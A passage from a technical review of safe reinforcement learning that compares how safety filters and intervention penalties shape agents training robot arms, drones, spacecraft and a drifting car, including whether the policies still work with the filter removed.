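The benchmark reports no test of a protected policy with its filter switched off. It therefore supports only the weakest form of the internalisation hypothesis, that penalised agents propose fewer unsafe actions while the filter is on. The evidence for that claim is good, because the comparison holds the task and the filter constant and changes only the record. Testing the policies without the filter would have been easy, since failures in simulation harm nobody and the violation counts of the unprotected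 agents were already available for comparison.

### Correcting a robot arm before it has to stop

Designers may want fewer interventions even if they plan to keep the filter. When a filter stops a robot arm abruptly, the stop strains the hardware and can startle people nearby, and the arm needs time to get moving again. Because the penalty had proved so hard to tune, Thumm and colleagues tried to prevent these stops by correcting the agent's actions earlier.

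In their task, a robot arm with six joints has to move its tip to a target while a person moves nearby. Each of the agent's actions lasts for several control steps. At every control step, the filter checks a trajectory of one more step of the intended movement followed by a complete stop. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during that trajectory and all the space the person could reach in the same time. If the two don't overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that the filter verified one step earlier. Because a verified stop is always available, the arm comes to rest before it can hit the person.

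The filter only looks one control step ahead before the stop, so it may approve the start of an action and then halt the arm partway through. The researchers therefore added a second check at the beginning of each action, which covers the whole movement followed by a stop. If this longer trajectory could lead to a collision, the program changes the action before the arm moves. It does so in one of two ways:

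- "Proactive replacement" draws random actions until one passes the longer check. If none passes within a fixed number of draws, the program uses a neutral action such as not moving.
- "Proactive projection" looks for the furthest point the arm can reach along a straight line towards its intended position without entering the space the person could occupy. If the arm is already inside that space, the program aims for the nearest point outside it.

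Neither method has to be perfect, because the original filter still runs underneath and can stop the arm at any time.

The researchers trained each type of agent for a million steps with five random seeds. Without the early corrections, a PPO agent triggered a fail-safe stop on as many as 7.5 per cent of steps at the start of training and 2.5 per cent later. Proactive replacement and proactive projection both reduced this to about 0.25 per cent. In an episode of the maximum length, 400 steps, that would mean one stop instead of ten. Replacement did not reduce the return, and projection reduced it slightly. A Lagrangian agent with a PID controller, which penalised stops to keep them below a limit, failed to combine good performance with few stops even after an extensive search for settings.

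Thumm and colleagues also ran the agents on a real arm. The ordinary filtered agent completed the task consistently. With early corrections, the arm moved away from the person more smoothly and stopped less often.

Random replacement worked less well in Safety Gym, a set of simulated benchmark tasks that includes Point-Button. A small robot had to avoid either fixed hazards or moving obstacles, and the researchers used ten seeds. Projection greatly reduced the number of stops in all four versions of the tasks. It slightly lowered the return, but the return was still higher than the Lagrangian agent's. Replacement prevented fewer stops because the random draws often failed to produce an acceptable action. Replacement had the better return in the arm task, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the task.

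In Point-Button, however, the Lagrangian agent learned from its penalties to press significantly fewer wrong buttons. The filter could not prevent these mistakes, because a button can change from right to wrong while the robot is touching it, even if the robot is stationary. A penalty can therefore cover requirements that a filter can't enforce, at least where an occasional breach is tolerable.

The tenfold reduction in stops is weak evidence of what the arm's policy learned. The 0.25 per cent figure counts only fail-safe stops, not actions that the program had already replaced or projected. Those earlier corrections are also interventions, since an intervention is defined as any change to a proposed action. The policy could be proposing as many dangerous movements as before, with the program now changing them before the arm has to brake.

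The agents also had less information than their filters. In Safety Gym, the filter received the exact position of every obstacle, while the agent had only distance readings in which one obstacle could hide another. The agent controlling the arm observed the direction to its target, but only the distance to the person's head. It couldn't tell which side the person was on, so even a well-chosen penalty couldn't have taught it to reliably pick the clear side.

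## Projecting actions onto the safe set: gradients or penalties

In the 2023 benchmark, the intervention penalty helped most when the filter used projection. Markgraf and colleagues suggest this is because projection hides from the agent how unsafe its proposed action was. They studied this in actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy network (the actor) together with a network that estimates the expected return (the critic). Training shifts the actor's actions towards those with higher estimates.

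### Two places for the projection

Let a be the action the policy proposes in state s, and e the action executed after projection. Markgraf and colleagues compare two designs that differ in where the boundary between the agent and its environment lies.

In the environment design ("safe environment RL"), the policy outputs the unprojected action a. The projection is part of the environment, whose workings the agent can't observe. The critic learns Q(s, a), the value of proposing a, and the learning algorithm needs no changes.

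In the policy design ("safe policy RL"), the projection is the last layer of the policy network. The critic learns Q(s, e), the value of executing action e in state s, and training also computes how e changes with the proposed action a. This requires a filter whose output depends on a. Cao and colleagues point out that a filter that switches to a fixed fallback action blocks the gradient, because the executed action no longer depends on the policy.

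Both designs have the same best achievable return, because every policy that proposes unsafe actions has a safe counterpart that executes the same actions after projection, and vice versa. Any difference in results therefore comes from how the agents learn.

### Action aliasing

Suppose the safe actions are the numbers from −1 to 1. Projection turns proposals of 2 and 5 into 1, so both earn the same reward and lead to the same next state, and the agent has no reason to prefer 2, although it is much closer to being safe. This action aliasing weakens the naive tuple under projection. If an action consists of two numbers, each limited to the same range, (2, 0.3) and (5, 0.3) both become (1, 0.3). More information is lost at a corner, where every proposal with both numbers above 1 becomes (1, 1).

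Aliasing can trap an agent even while the filter is on. Suppose executing action e has value −(e − 0.5)², so the best action is 0.5, with a value of 0. An agent that proposes 2 executes 1 and gets −0.25. To do better, it must propose less than 1, but a small step from 2 to 1.9 still executes 1 and gets the same value.

The gradient shows where the information disappears. If the policy is deterministic and has weights θ, the two designs update it in these directions, averaged over the states the agent visits:

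Environment design: ∂a/∂θ × ∂Q(s, a)/∂a

Policy design: ∂a/∂θ × ∂e/∂a × ∂Q(s, e)/∂e

In the environment design, Q(s, a) is −0.25 for every proposal above 1, so its slope at 2 is zero. In the policy design, the critic's slope at the executed action is −1, which correctly points towards a lower action. But the projection's slope, ∂e/∂a, is zero at 2, so the product of the two, which is the gradient the policy receives, is also zero. With two-dimensional actions, the projection removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the edge, so the policy can still move along the edge until it reaches a corner. In an illustration from the navigation task, the policy got stuck at a corner.

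The projection always removes this part of the gradient in the policy design, whereas in the environment design the critic is completely flat only if it is perfect. A neural network critic tends to smooth out the kink at 1, and the remaining slope may bring the policy back to the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm in the policy design.

Errors in the critic can also make the gradient point the wrong way. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, argue that actor-critic methods can overvalue unsafe proposals that the filter corrected. In their experiments with simulated robots, agents trained using SAC with a filter collided in 98 per cent of episodes when they ran without the filter.

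### Policies that choose at random

The update of a stochastic policy makes each proposed action more or less probable according to its advantage, without passing a gradient through the projection. Algorithms such as advantage actor-critic (A2C) calculate the advantage from the rewards and the estimated values of states. Neither the rewards nor these values depend on whether the projection counts as part of the policy or the environment, so both designs produce identical updates.

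Aliasing still affects these policies, because proposals of 2 and 5 have the same advantage. The agent can learn to lower its proposals only by comparing them with ones that land in the safe range. If proposals are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2.3 per cent of them fall below 1. If the mean drifts to 3.5, only about one in 3.5 million does.

### An earlier argument for correcting the gradient

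Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, worried about what happens if the gradient ignores the projection. They proved that the update for a deterministic policy needs an extra factor, a matrix M:

∂a/∂θ × M × ∂A(s, e)/∂e

A is the advantage of the executed action, and M corresponds to ∂e/∂a in the policy design. When the safe set has flat sides, M keeps the part of the gradient parallel to the edge and removes the perpendicular part. An algorithm that omits M generally follows a biased gradient.

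In the example, however, the biased gradient would have helped. Without M, the update follows the critic's slope of −1 and moves the proposal from 2 back towards 0.5. With M, the update is zero. This is correct, because a small change to the proposal makes no difference, but it leaves the proposal at 2.

Omitting M causes trouble when the best action lies outside the safe set. If the safe set ends at 1 and the value of executing e is −(e − 3)², the slope at 1 is 4. The update without M then pushes the proposal from 2 to 5 and further, even though the agent keeps executing 1. Because the network shares weights across states, these useless updates can also change its proposals in other states.

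For stochastic policies, Gros and colleagues give a simpler rule that combines the advantage of the executed action with the probability of the proposed one. Projection moves all unsafe proposals onto the boundary of the safe set, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density to differentiate. Using the executed action for both would cause the same errors that PPO makes with the safe-action tuple.

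They also advise against projecting the choices of a Q-learning agent. Suppose the actions 1.5, 1 and 0 have values of 10, 3 and 6. The agent proposes 1.5, which is unsafe, and the filter executes 1, the nearest safe action, although 0 is also safe and has twice the value. The remedy is to pick the best safe action, as in masking, and to apply the same restriction in the learning update. The paper's only simulation tests the rule for stochastic policies on a small two-dimensional system and does not compare it with an uncorrected version.

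### Penalising the distance

An intervention penalty can tell the agent what the projection hides. Markgraf and colleagues use the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, times a weight w:

h = w × ‖a − e‖²

The penalty is now w for a proposal of 2 and 16w for a proposal of 5. Its slope is 2w at 2 and 8w at 5, so it pushes harder on proposals further outside the safe set. In the environment design, the program subtracts h from the reward, and the critic learns the penalties along with the rewards.

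The same subtraction does not solve the problem in the policy design, because the program still multiplies the critic's slope by the projection's zero slope. One alternative from earlier research is a distance loss, which adds h directly to the quantity the actor minimises. Unlike the cost that Coursey and colleagues added to the loss, this term changes the gradient, because the program calculates it from the policy's output. However, the distance loss accounts for only the current step, and it stops affecting the policy once the proposed action reaches the edge of the safe set.

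The paper's own proposal is a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the total of present and future penalties from the proposed action:

Q_pen(s, a) = expected value of h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + …

After each step, the program trains it towards the target

w × ‖a − e‖² + γ × Q_pen(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next proposed action. The policy then follows the gradient

∂a/∂θ × ∂e/∂a × ∂Q(s, e)/∂e − ∂a/∂θ × ∂Q_pen(s, a)/∂a

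The second term bypasses the projection, so it does not vanish when the first one does. Suppose w is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent proposes 2 now, 1.5 at the next step and only safe actions after that. The distance loss is 1, while the penalty critic's estimate should be 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.225. An action on the edge incurs no immediate penalty, but it may lead to a state where the filter has to correct the next action. The penalty critic can therefore push the policy past the edge into the interior of the safe set.

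Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, instead soften the projection during training, so that it moves an unsafe proposal most of the way to the edge. This divides the gradient perpendicular to the edge by 1 + κ rather than deleting it. With κ at 4 and the edge at 1, a proposal of 2 becomes 1.2 and a fifth of that gradient survives. An exact projection still corrects the actions the robots execute. In simulations of three-robot teams carrying a shared load through gates and corridors, the share of unsafe proposals fell from 24.2 to 12.4 per cent, and the success rate rose from 59.3 to 67.7 per cent. The researchers call this "partial internalization", but they kept the filter on in deployment.

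### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared the designs on four tasks. Two involve balancing, one with a pendulum and the other with a quadrotor. In the energy task, the agent controls a battery and a heat pump to keep a building comfortable at low cost. In the navigation task, a point-like robot has to reach a goal among three obstacles, at least one of which always lies between the start and the goal.

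They trained deterministic policies with TD3 and stochastic ones with A2C, tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and repeated each training run seven times. The table gives the mean return for TD3 and, in brackets, the mean number of interventions, apparently per episode. The results for each remedy are from the penalty weight that gave it the highest return. The returns probably exclude penalties, since they are used to compare designs that apply penalties differently.

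| Task | Environment design | With reward penalty | Policy design | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.0) | −13.2 (0.0) | −10.5 (4.1) | −8.1 (1.3) | −7.5 (16.5) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Energy | −16.1 (17.2) | −18.7 (3.1) | −26.5 (23.0) | −13.6 (15.8) | −12.6 (11.7) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |

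As predicted, the unmodified policy design did worse than the environment design in the three harder tasks, where some of its training runs never converged. Both remedies raised its return in every task, and the penalty critic worked better than the other remedy in all but navigation.

Choosing the best of four weights after the test slightly overstates the benefit of the remedies, and the returns varied widely. On the quadrotor, the standard deviation was 6.8 without a penalty and 11.8 with the best reward penalty, while the means differed by only 6.6. The distance-loss figures for the energy task may also be unreliable, because the paper lists identical ones for A2C, probably through a copying error.

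A higher return did not always come with fewer interventions. The pendulum agent with the penalty critic had the best return in its row but also the most interventions. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty improved the return and cut interventions by three quarters, but the filter still corrected the agent about 46 times per episode, which apparently lasted 200 steps. The filter was on in all these tests, so they show only how much the agents relied on it.

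The largest gain was for A2C on the pendulum. Without a penalty, its return was −177 with 170 interventions. A penalty weight of 0.5 raised the return to −25 and reduced interventions to 0.5. A weight of 2 helped much less, with a return of −156 and 39 interventions.

### Why navigation needed a low weight

The next table shows what the weight of the reward penalty did in the environment design, again with interventions in brackets.

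| Weight | Pendulum, TD3 | Quadrotor, TD3 | Energy, TD3 | Navigation, TD3 | Navigation, A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 (0.0) | −49.4 (194) | −16.1 (17.2) | −34.2 (84) | −19.5 (57) |
| 0.1 | −13.2 (0.0) | −49.8 (170) | −18.7 (3.1) | −34.2 (86) | −22.0 (66) |
| 0.5 | −29.3 (0.0) | −43.8 (64) | −20.0 (0.4) | −32.7 (80) | −41.3 (97) |
| 1 | −23.3 (0.1) | −43.3 (66) | −23.1 (0.0) | −39.1 (94) | −50.2 (100) |
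| 2 | −45.5 (0.0) | −42.8 (46) | −20.9 (0.0) | −48.1 (97) | −56.1 (100) |

On the quadrotor, as in the benchmark, safety and performance go together, so even the highest penalty weight helped. In navigation, the shortest path passes close to the obstacles, so the best action for the task is usually unsafe, and the best safe action lies on the edge of the safe set. TD3 did slightly better with a weight of 0.5 than with no penalty, and A2C did best with no penalty.

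In the one-dimensional example, a high penalty weight moves the policy away from the edge. Suppose the task value rises by 0.1 for each unit of the executed action, so that the best safe action is 1, and exploration adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. As in the drone example, a policy centred on the edge incurs the penalty half the time. With a weight of 0.1, the best centre for the policy is about 1.11, which the filter trims to 1 once the noise is off. With a weight of 2, the best centre is about 0.82, so the agent stays too far from the edge even without noise.

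This also explains why the distance loss did well with TD3 in navigation. It stops pushing actions once they reach the edge of the safe set, which is where the policy should be, and the return stayed between −26 and −29 at every weight. The penalty critic pushes actions further into the safe set, and the return fell from −31 at a weight of 0.5 to −42 at a weight of 2.

The example doesn't show why interventions became more frequent as the weight rose. A robot that has failed to learn to get around an obstacle may be pressing against the edge of the safe set at every step. The penalty would do little to stop this if the corrections were small, because 100 corrections of 0.1 add up to the same penalty as one correction of 1. An agent can therefore reduce its total penalty while needing the filter more often.

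### Choosing a design

For A2C and similar algorithms, the two designs perform the same, so the simpler environment design is enough. For deterministic policies, Markgraf and colleagues recommend the unmodified environment design as a strong baseline, particularly where a penalty is hard to scale. In their statistical tests, at least one remedied version of the policy design always matched or beat the environment design with a reward penalty. But training took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long, because it requires differentiating the projection. Krasowski and colleagues had advised against projection altogether, partly because small numerical errors can leave the filter's calculation without a solution.

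Later evidence makes the environment design look less dependable without a penalty. Markgraf and colleagues saw no convergence problems with this design and suggested that an imperfect critic protects it. But Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found that 4 of 10 training runs stalled because the critic had become flat. Penalising the filter's corrections prevented the stalls, but training the critic on executed actions did not.

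## Drones and spacecraft trained with safety filters

Unlike Markgraf and colleagues, two other teams tested their policies both with and without the filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, published in final form in January 2025, Federico Pizarro Bejarano, Lukas Brunke and Angela Schoellig trained agents to fly a small quadrotor drone and varied the size of the intervention penalty. Nathaniel Hamilton, Kyle Dunlap, Taylor Johnson and Kerianne Hobbs had earlier trained 880 agents, most of them to dock a spacecraft, for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. In both studies, some agents that did well with the filter failed without it. Penalties made this less common, but agents that could do their task without the filter still broke safety limits.

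### How a predictive safety filter works

The drone flew behind a predictive safety filter, a design that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) set out in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. The water-tank shield relied on a list of safe positions computed in advance. A predictive filter instead searches for an escape plan at every step. It needs a model of the system and a small set of states, such as hovering well inside the permitted area, in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. At each step, the filter does the following:

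1. It searches for sequences of actions that keep the predicted states within the limits and end in the known safe set after a fixed number of steps.
2. Among these sequences, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal.
3. It executes that first action, keeps the rest of the plan in reserve, and starts again at the next step.

If the proposed action is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest safe action (a projection). If the filter can't find a new plan, it continues with the previous one, which still leads to the safe set.

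Suppose a drone is flying at 1.2 metres per second towards a limit half a metre away. It can change its speed by at most 0.2 metres per second in each step of a tenth of a second. If the policy proposes full acceleration, then one step later the drone would be moving at 1.4 metres per second with 0.37 metres left, but it would need 0.49 metres to stop. The filter therefore cuts the acceleration to about 15 per cent of the maximum, which leaves just enough room to brake. The full plan, including this step and the braking, takes eight steps. A filter that planned only five steps ahead would find no plan, because the drone can't stop in half a second.

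Real drones don't follow a model exactly, so the filter puts a margin around the predicted path and keeps the whole margin within the limits.

### Three changes to the training

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues gave a simulated drone five seconds to fly a figure eight. The agent set the thrust of four rotors 50 times a second. Its reward at each step was exp(−2d²), where d is the distance in metres from the intended position, so a perfect flight would have a return of 250. The safety limits covered position, speed, tilt and rotation, and the permitted area ended just short of the outermost points of the path. The researchers used PPO and made three changes to ordinary training:

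- **Filtered actions.** The filter corrects unsafe actions during training. The learning tuple keeps the proposed action, as PPO requires.
- **Penalised corrections.** The program subtracts α × ‖proposed action − executed action‖² from the reward. In the researchers' trials, this squared penalty worked best.
- **Safe starts.** The program draws a random starting state and checks whether the filter can find a plan from there. If not, it draws another.

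They trained agents with every combination of these changes, setting α to 1. Filtering prevented nearly all violations during training. Safe starts sped up learning and raised the return. Penalising corrections also raised the return and made the control smoother. Agents with all three changes had the highest return.

Smoothness matters because filters often cause jerky control. An earlier paper by the same team, *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023), describes how a controller keeps heading for a limit and the filter keeps turning it back. This "chattering" can also weaken the safety guarantee, because the filter's model may be inaccurate for such rapid changes.

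Some combinations penalised the corrections the filter would have made but let the drone carry out the unsafe action. The Snake experiment did not include this arrangement. However, the study reports filter-free tests only for agents with all three changes or none.

### Performance with and without the filter

The main comparison is between agents trained with all three changes, at four values of α, and agents trained normally with a constant violation penalty, β. The researchers trained five policies for each setting and tested them from the same 100 starting states. The returns below exclude penalties, and the jerkiness score measures how much the rotor commands changed from step to step with the filter on.

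| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Jerkiness | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 0 | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 ± 17.0 | 82.8% |
| Ordinary, β = 0.01 | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 | 10.0 ± 13.8 | 78.0% |
| Ordinary, β = 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 4.7 ± 2.9 | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, β = 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 74.5% |
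| All changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 ± 2.9 | 0.23% |
| All changes, α = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 ± 3.3 | 0.22% |
| All changes, α = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 ± 3.0 | 0.22% |
| All changes, α = 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 ± 3.1 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, the return was highest at an α of 1. It was 3.8 points higher than with the best violation penalty, but the difference may be due to chance. If all 500 test flights per setting were independent, the standard error of the difference would be just under 1 point. But flights by the same policy share its flaws, and if most of the variation came from the five training runs, the standard error could be as high as 9 points.

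The comparison also favours the filtered agents, because only they had safe starts. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found that some had changed the starting conditions only for the safe agents. Almost all the claimed improvements vanished once they corrected this and similar inconsistencies.

The difference in training violations is too large for either problem to account for it. Ordinary agents spent most of their training outside the limits, even with a penalty, and training with a β above 1 did not converge. The filtered agents still had a violation rate of 0.2 per cent because the researchers let the filter exceed a limit slightly when it could find no other plan. In the tests, none of the trained policies violated a limit with the filter on.

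The agent that earned the highest return with the filter on could barely fly with it off. Its unfiltered return was 31.2, which a drone would earn by following the path perfectly for about 0.6 seconds and then leaving it altogether. At an α of 0.1, the equivalent time is less than a quarter of a second.

Raising α from 1 to 10 lowered the average return by only 3.4 points with the filter on and restored it with the filter off. But the spread was 50 without the filter and 14 with it, which suggests that some unfiltered flights still went badly wrong. These figures would result if about one flight in twenty earned almost nothing and the rest averaged 222. At an α of 100, the spread was only slightly larger without the filter than with it, so complete failures were probably rare.

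The larger penalties restored the drone's ability to fly its course without the filter, but every policy still committed violations when flying this way. Larger penalties of either kind reduced their number, though even an α of 100 did not eliminate them.

### Why a small penalty left the drone dependent

In theory, any positive α should be enough, as in the ledge example. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues agree, but add that this is not guaranteed for a policy trained in practice.

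A squared penalty does little to discourage small corrections. Suppose the filter changes the action by 0.1 at every step of a 250-step flight. The total penalty is 0.25 points at an α of 0.1, 2.5 at 1, 25 at 10 and 250 at 100. With an α of 1, an agent that needed correcting at every step would lose only about 1 per cent of its return. To avoid this loss, it would have to learn to make corrections that the filter works out by planning 20 steps ahead. With the filter off, the small errors can add up and take the drone into unfamiliar states.

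The size of the penalty also depends on the units of the action. Halving the unit would double the numerical value of the same thrust and quadruple the penalty, so another system would need its own search for a suitable α.

### The cost of adding a filter after training

Agents trained without the filter performed worse when the researchers switched the filter on. The return of the ordinary agent with no penalty fell from 222.1 to 200.2. Obeying the limits explains only part of this drop, because the best filtered agent reached 214.1 under the same limits.

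Yun and colleagues found a larger performance loss when their drone flew a vertical loop. When they added a filter only after training, every flight was safe, but the tracking error was 41 to 45 per cent higher than for a policy trained with the filter. Zhang and colleagues also report a lower return in *FAITH* when the policy did not train through the filter. However, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a sufficiently permissive filter need not reduce final performance.

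Training with the filter takes more computing time. In the drone simulation, a training step took 11.6 milliseconds with all three changes and an α of 1, compared with 2.3 milliseconds in ordinary training. Agents with filtered actions and safe starts reached a return of 200 in 40 per cent as many steps, so they still needed about twice the computing time. But on a real drone that acts 50 times a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds with or without a filter, so fewer steps would mean less flying time and fewer chances to crash.

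### Flights with a real drone

For the real flights, the researchers trained the policies in a more realistic simulation and added random disturbances. The agent chose only the drone's tilt, and the drone's built-in controller managed the rotors. Each policy then flew a figure eight twice in 15 seconds with the filter on. The maximum return was 375, again excluding penalties.

| Training | Return | Jerkiness | Training steps in violation |
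|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 0 | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 ± 15.9 | 47.7% ± 14.6 |
| Ordinary, β = 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 ± 5.0 | 14.3% ± 12.8 |
| All changes, α = 0.1 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 234.8 ± 13.0 | 11.9% ± 10.9 |
| All changes, α = 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 ± 6.0 | 6.3% ± 7.5 |
| All changes, α = 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 ± 8.7 | 2.7% ± 3.0 |

The filtered agents clearly outperformed the agent with no penalty, but an agent trained with a violation penalty of 1 did nearly as well as the best filtered agent and gave smoother control. No filtered agent beat the penalised agent on both measures. The filter increased the time per training step by only about 14 per cent, because the realistic simulation was already slow.

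The filter's guarantee was also weaker on the real drone, because it did not cover rare large errors in the model. The largest error the researchers measured was 0.127, but most were far smaller. To keep the filter from being too cautious, they built it for errors of up to 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations.

### Training spacecraft to dock

Hamilton and colleagues tested four filters. Two replace an unsafe action with one from a backup controller. The other two use projection based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe set. In each pair, one filter uses a safe set computed in advance, while the other simulates the backup controller to check whether it could still prevent a violation.

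Some agents trained without a filter, with or without a violation penalty. Others trained with a filter and either no penalty, penalties, or the safe-action tuple. The researchers used both PPO and the off-policy algorithm SAC, trained ten agents for each combination, and tested each final policy in 100 episodes with the filter on and 100 with it off.

On an inverted pendulum, where safety and performance go together, most agents did equally well either way, but the SAC agents trained with a filter but no penalty were not perfectly safe without the filter. Their episodes averaged 199.807 out of 200 steps, with a standard deviation of 6.1, which matches a single fall after seven steps in 1,000 episodes.

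PPO with the safe-action tuple was the exception. Its return, excluding penalties, was 851 with the filter and 307 without it, out of a possible 1,000. With the same tuple, SAC's return was no lower without the filter. This difference fits the earlier calculation of how substitute actions distort PPO's updates.

In the docking task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit falls from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres, so an agent can obey the limit and still arrive too fast to dock. Approaching the other craft earns 1 to 1.6 points in total, and docking earns another 1.

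The next table shows results for PPO agents on the two-dimensional version of this task, all tested with the filter off. The filtered agents trained with the filter that combines replacement with a safe set computed in advance.

| Training | Episodes ending in docking | Steps above the speed limit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 47% | 132 |
| Filter, no penalty | 83% | 155 |
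| No filter, violation penalty | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter and penalties | 89% | 1.2 |

The filter alone did not make the policy slow down, whereas penalties reduced speeding by about 99 per cent with or without a filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shaping the reward is generally more important than safe exploration. They rank violation penalties without a filter as the most effective training method, and penalties with a filter second, for cases where training itself has to be safe.

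The differences in docking rates are less reliable. For each of the four filter comparisons, the researchers repeated the unfiltered training with a violation penalty. These four groups should differ only by chance, but their docking rates without a filter were 68, 69, 93 and 76 per cent. The gap between 68 and 89 per cent in the table could therefore also be due to chance.

Other studies do not always test the filter and the penalty separately. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Without the filter and its penalty, a simulated quadrotor needed commands more often and flew less steadily. Because both were missing, the result doesn't show which of them had helped.

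### Why penalties worked with some filters only

Penalties did not always prevent agents from depending on the filter. The next table covers the PPO agents that trained with both a filter and penalties. It leaves out projection with a simulated backup in three dimensions, where almost no agent docked with the filter on, regardless of how it was trained.

| Task and filter | Interventions per episode, filter on | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps above the speed limit, filter off |
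|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, replacement, safe set in advance | 1.1 | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| 2D, replacement, simulated backup | 108 | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| 2D, projection, safe set in advance | 199 | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| 2D, projection, simulated backup | 205 | 95% | 77% | 156 |
| 3D, replacement, safe set in advance | 0 | 94% | 93% | 1.0 |
| 3D, replacement, simulated backup | 0.001 | 89% | 92% | 1.2 |
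| 3D, projection, safe set in advance | 65 | 89% | 89% | 6.0 |

Hamilton and colleagues favour replacing unsafe actions, using a safe set computed in advance, because agents trained this way performed consistently and did not become dependent on the filter. They suggest that replacement lets the agent explore freely until it is about to reach the safety limit, whereas projection repeatedly steers it away from that limit.

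The sizes of the penalties may also explain this. The penalty was 0.001 points for each intervention and at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. Most of the filters evidently let some speeding through. With most filters on, agents trained without penalties had average test returns between about −10 and −36. These returns include penalties, and the intervention penalties alone could not have lowered them that much. Agents that trained with penalties behind these filters would have received the larger penalty whenever they went too fast, so they had a strong reason to slow down.

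With replacement by a simulated backup in two dimensions, however, training with penalties did not reduce speeding once the filter was removed. Agents trained with and without penalties both exceeded the speed limit on 148 steps per episode. With the filter on, the agents trained without penalties had an average return of about 2, so the filter must have prevented nearly all speeding. An agent training with penalties would therefore have avoided the larger penalty for violations and lost only about 0.11 points for 108 interventions, which gave it little incentive to change.

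The projection results fit this explanation. With the filter on, these agents had returns of nearly 2, so they had learned to avoid the larger penalty. But in two dimensions they still needed about 200 interventions per episode, for a total penalty of only 0.2 points.

Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence on the filter was more common with PPO than with SAC, but their docking results are weak evidence for this difference. The SAC agents docked in at most 11 per cent of episodes, partly because the researchers had kept rewards chosen for PPO, so their docking rate had little room to fall. Their speeding shows that they also depended on the filter. In two dimensions, SAC agents trained with penalties and the replacement filter with a simulated backup exceeded the speed limit on 341 steps per episode when the filter was removed.

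### Where the two studies agree

Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work, and the drone study tested it. Both sets of results suggest that an agent can learn to accept a small intervention penalty in return for the filter's help. *CBF-RL* (2025) also found that a navigation policy trained with a filter alone did much worse when the filter was removed.

The studies also all show that an agent can perform well without the filter and still be unsafe. Even the docking agents that depended least on the filter exceeded the speed limit on about one of the roughly 700 steps in each episode. This is minor compared with a crash, but it would break a rule that allows no violations. Hamilton and colleagues define dependence by the drop in return and docking rate when the filter is removed, so an agent can count as independent and still speed occasionally.

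Chance plays a large part in both studies. Hamilton and colleagues found that the random seed could determine whether agents with the same training became dependent on the filter. The drone's unfiltered returns also varied widely. One successful policy is therefore poor evidence about a training method, and a designer who wants to remove the filter has to test the policy that will run without it.

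The two teams nevertheless give different advice because they evaluate the agent differently. Hamilton and colleagues rank training methods by how the agent performs without the filter, so they prefer a violation penalty alone when accidents during training are acceptable. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues intend to keep the filter on after training, so they choose α for the best filtered performance. They can accept an agent that can't fly without the filter, as long as the filter never fails.

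### Later spacecraft and a drifting car

In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents to inspect another spacecraft by flying round it. The filter enforced limits on speed, distance, direction, temperature and power, and the agents received no penalty when it intervened. In the final tests, agents trained and tested with the filter violated a limit on 0.2 per cent of steps, compared with 4.7 per cent for agents trained and tested without it. Most of the unfiltered agents' violations were of the speed limit, which did not help with the inspection.

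Both groups completed the task, but the filtered agents used 46 per cent more fuel. Their return was 2.02, compared with 2.15 without the filter, and the extra fuel accounts for about 0.10 of that difference. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the extra fuel use to the manoeuvres needed to avoid unsafe states. They tested each policy only under the conditions it had trained in, so the results don't show whether the filtered agents had become dependent on the filter.

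Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained a simulated car to drift along a curved path. A predictive filter adjusted the curve that the agent told the car to follow, and again the reward included no penalty for these adjustments. The corrections were large early in training and shrank as the agent improved. This may be because the task reward already penalised straying from the path, which the filter also prevented.

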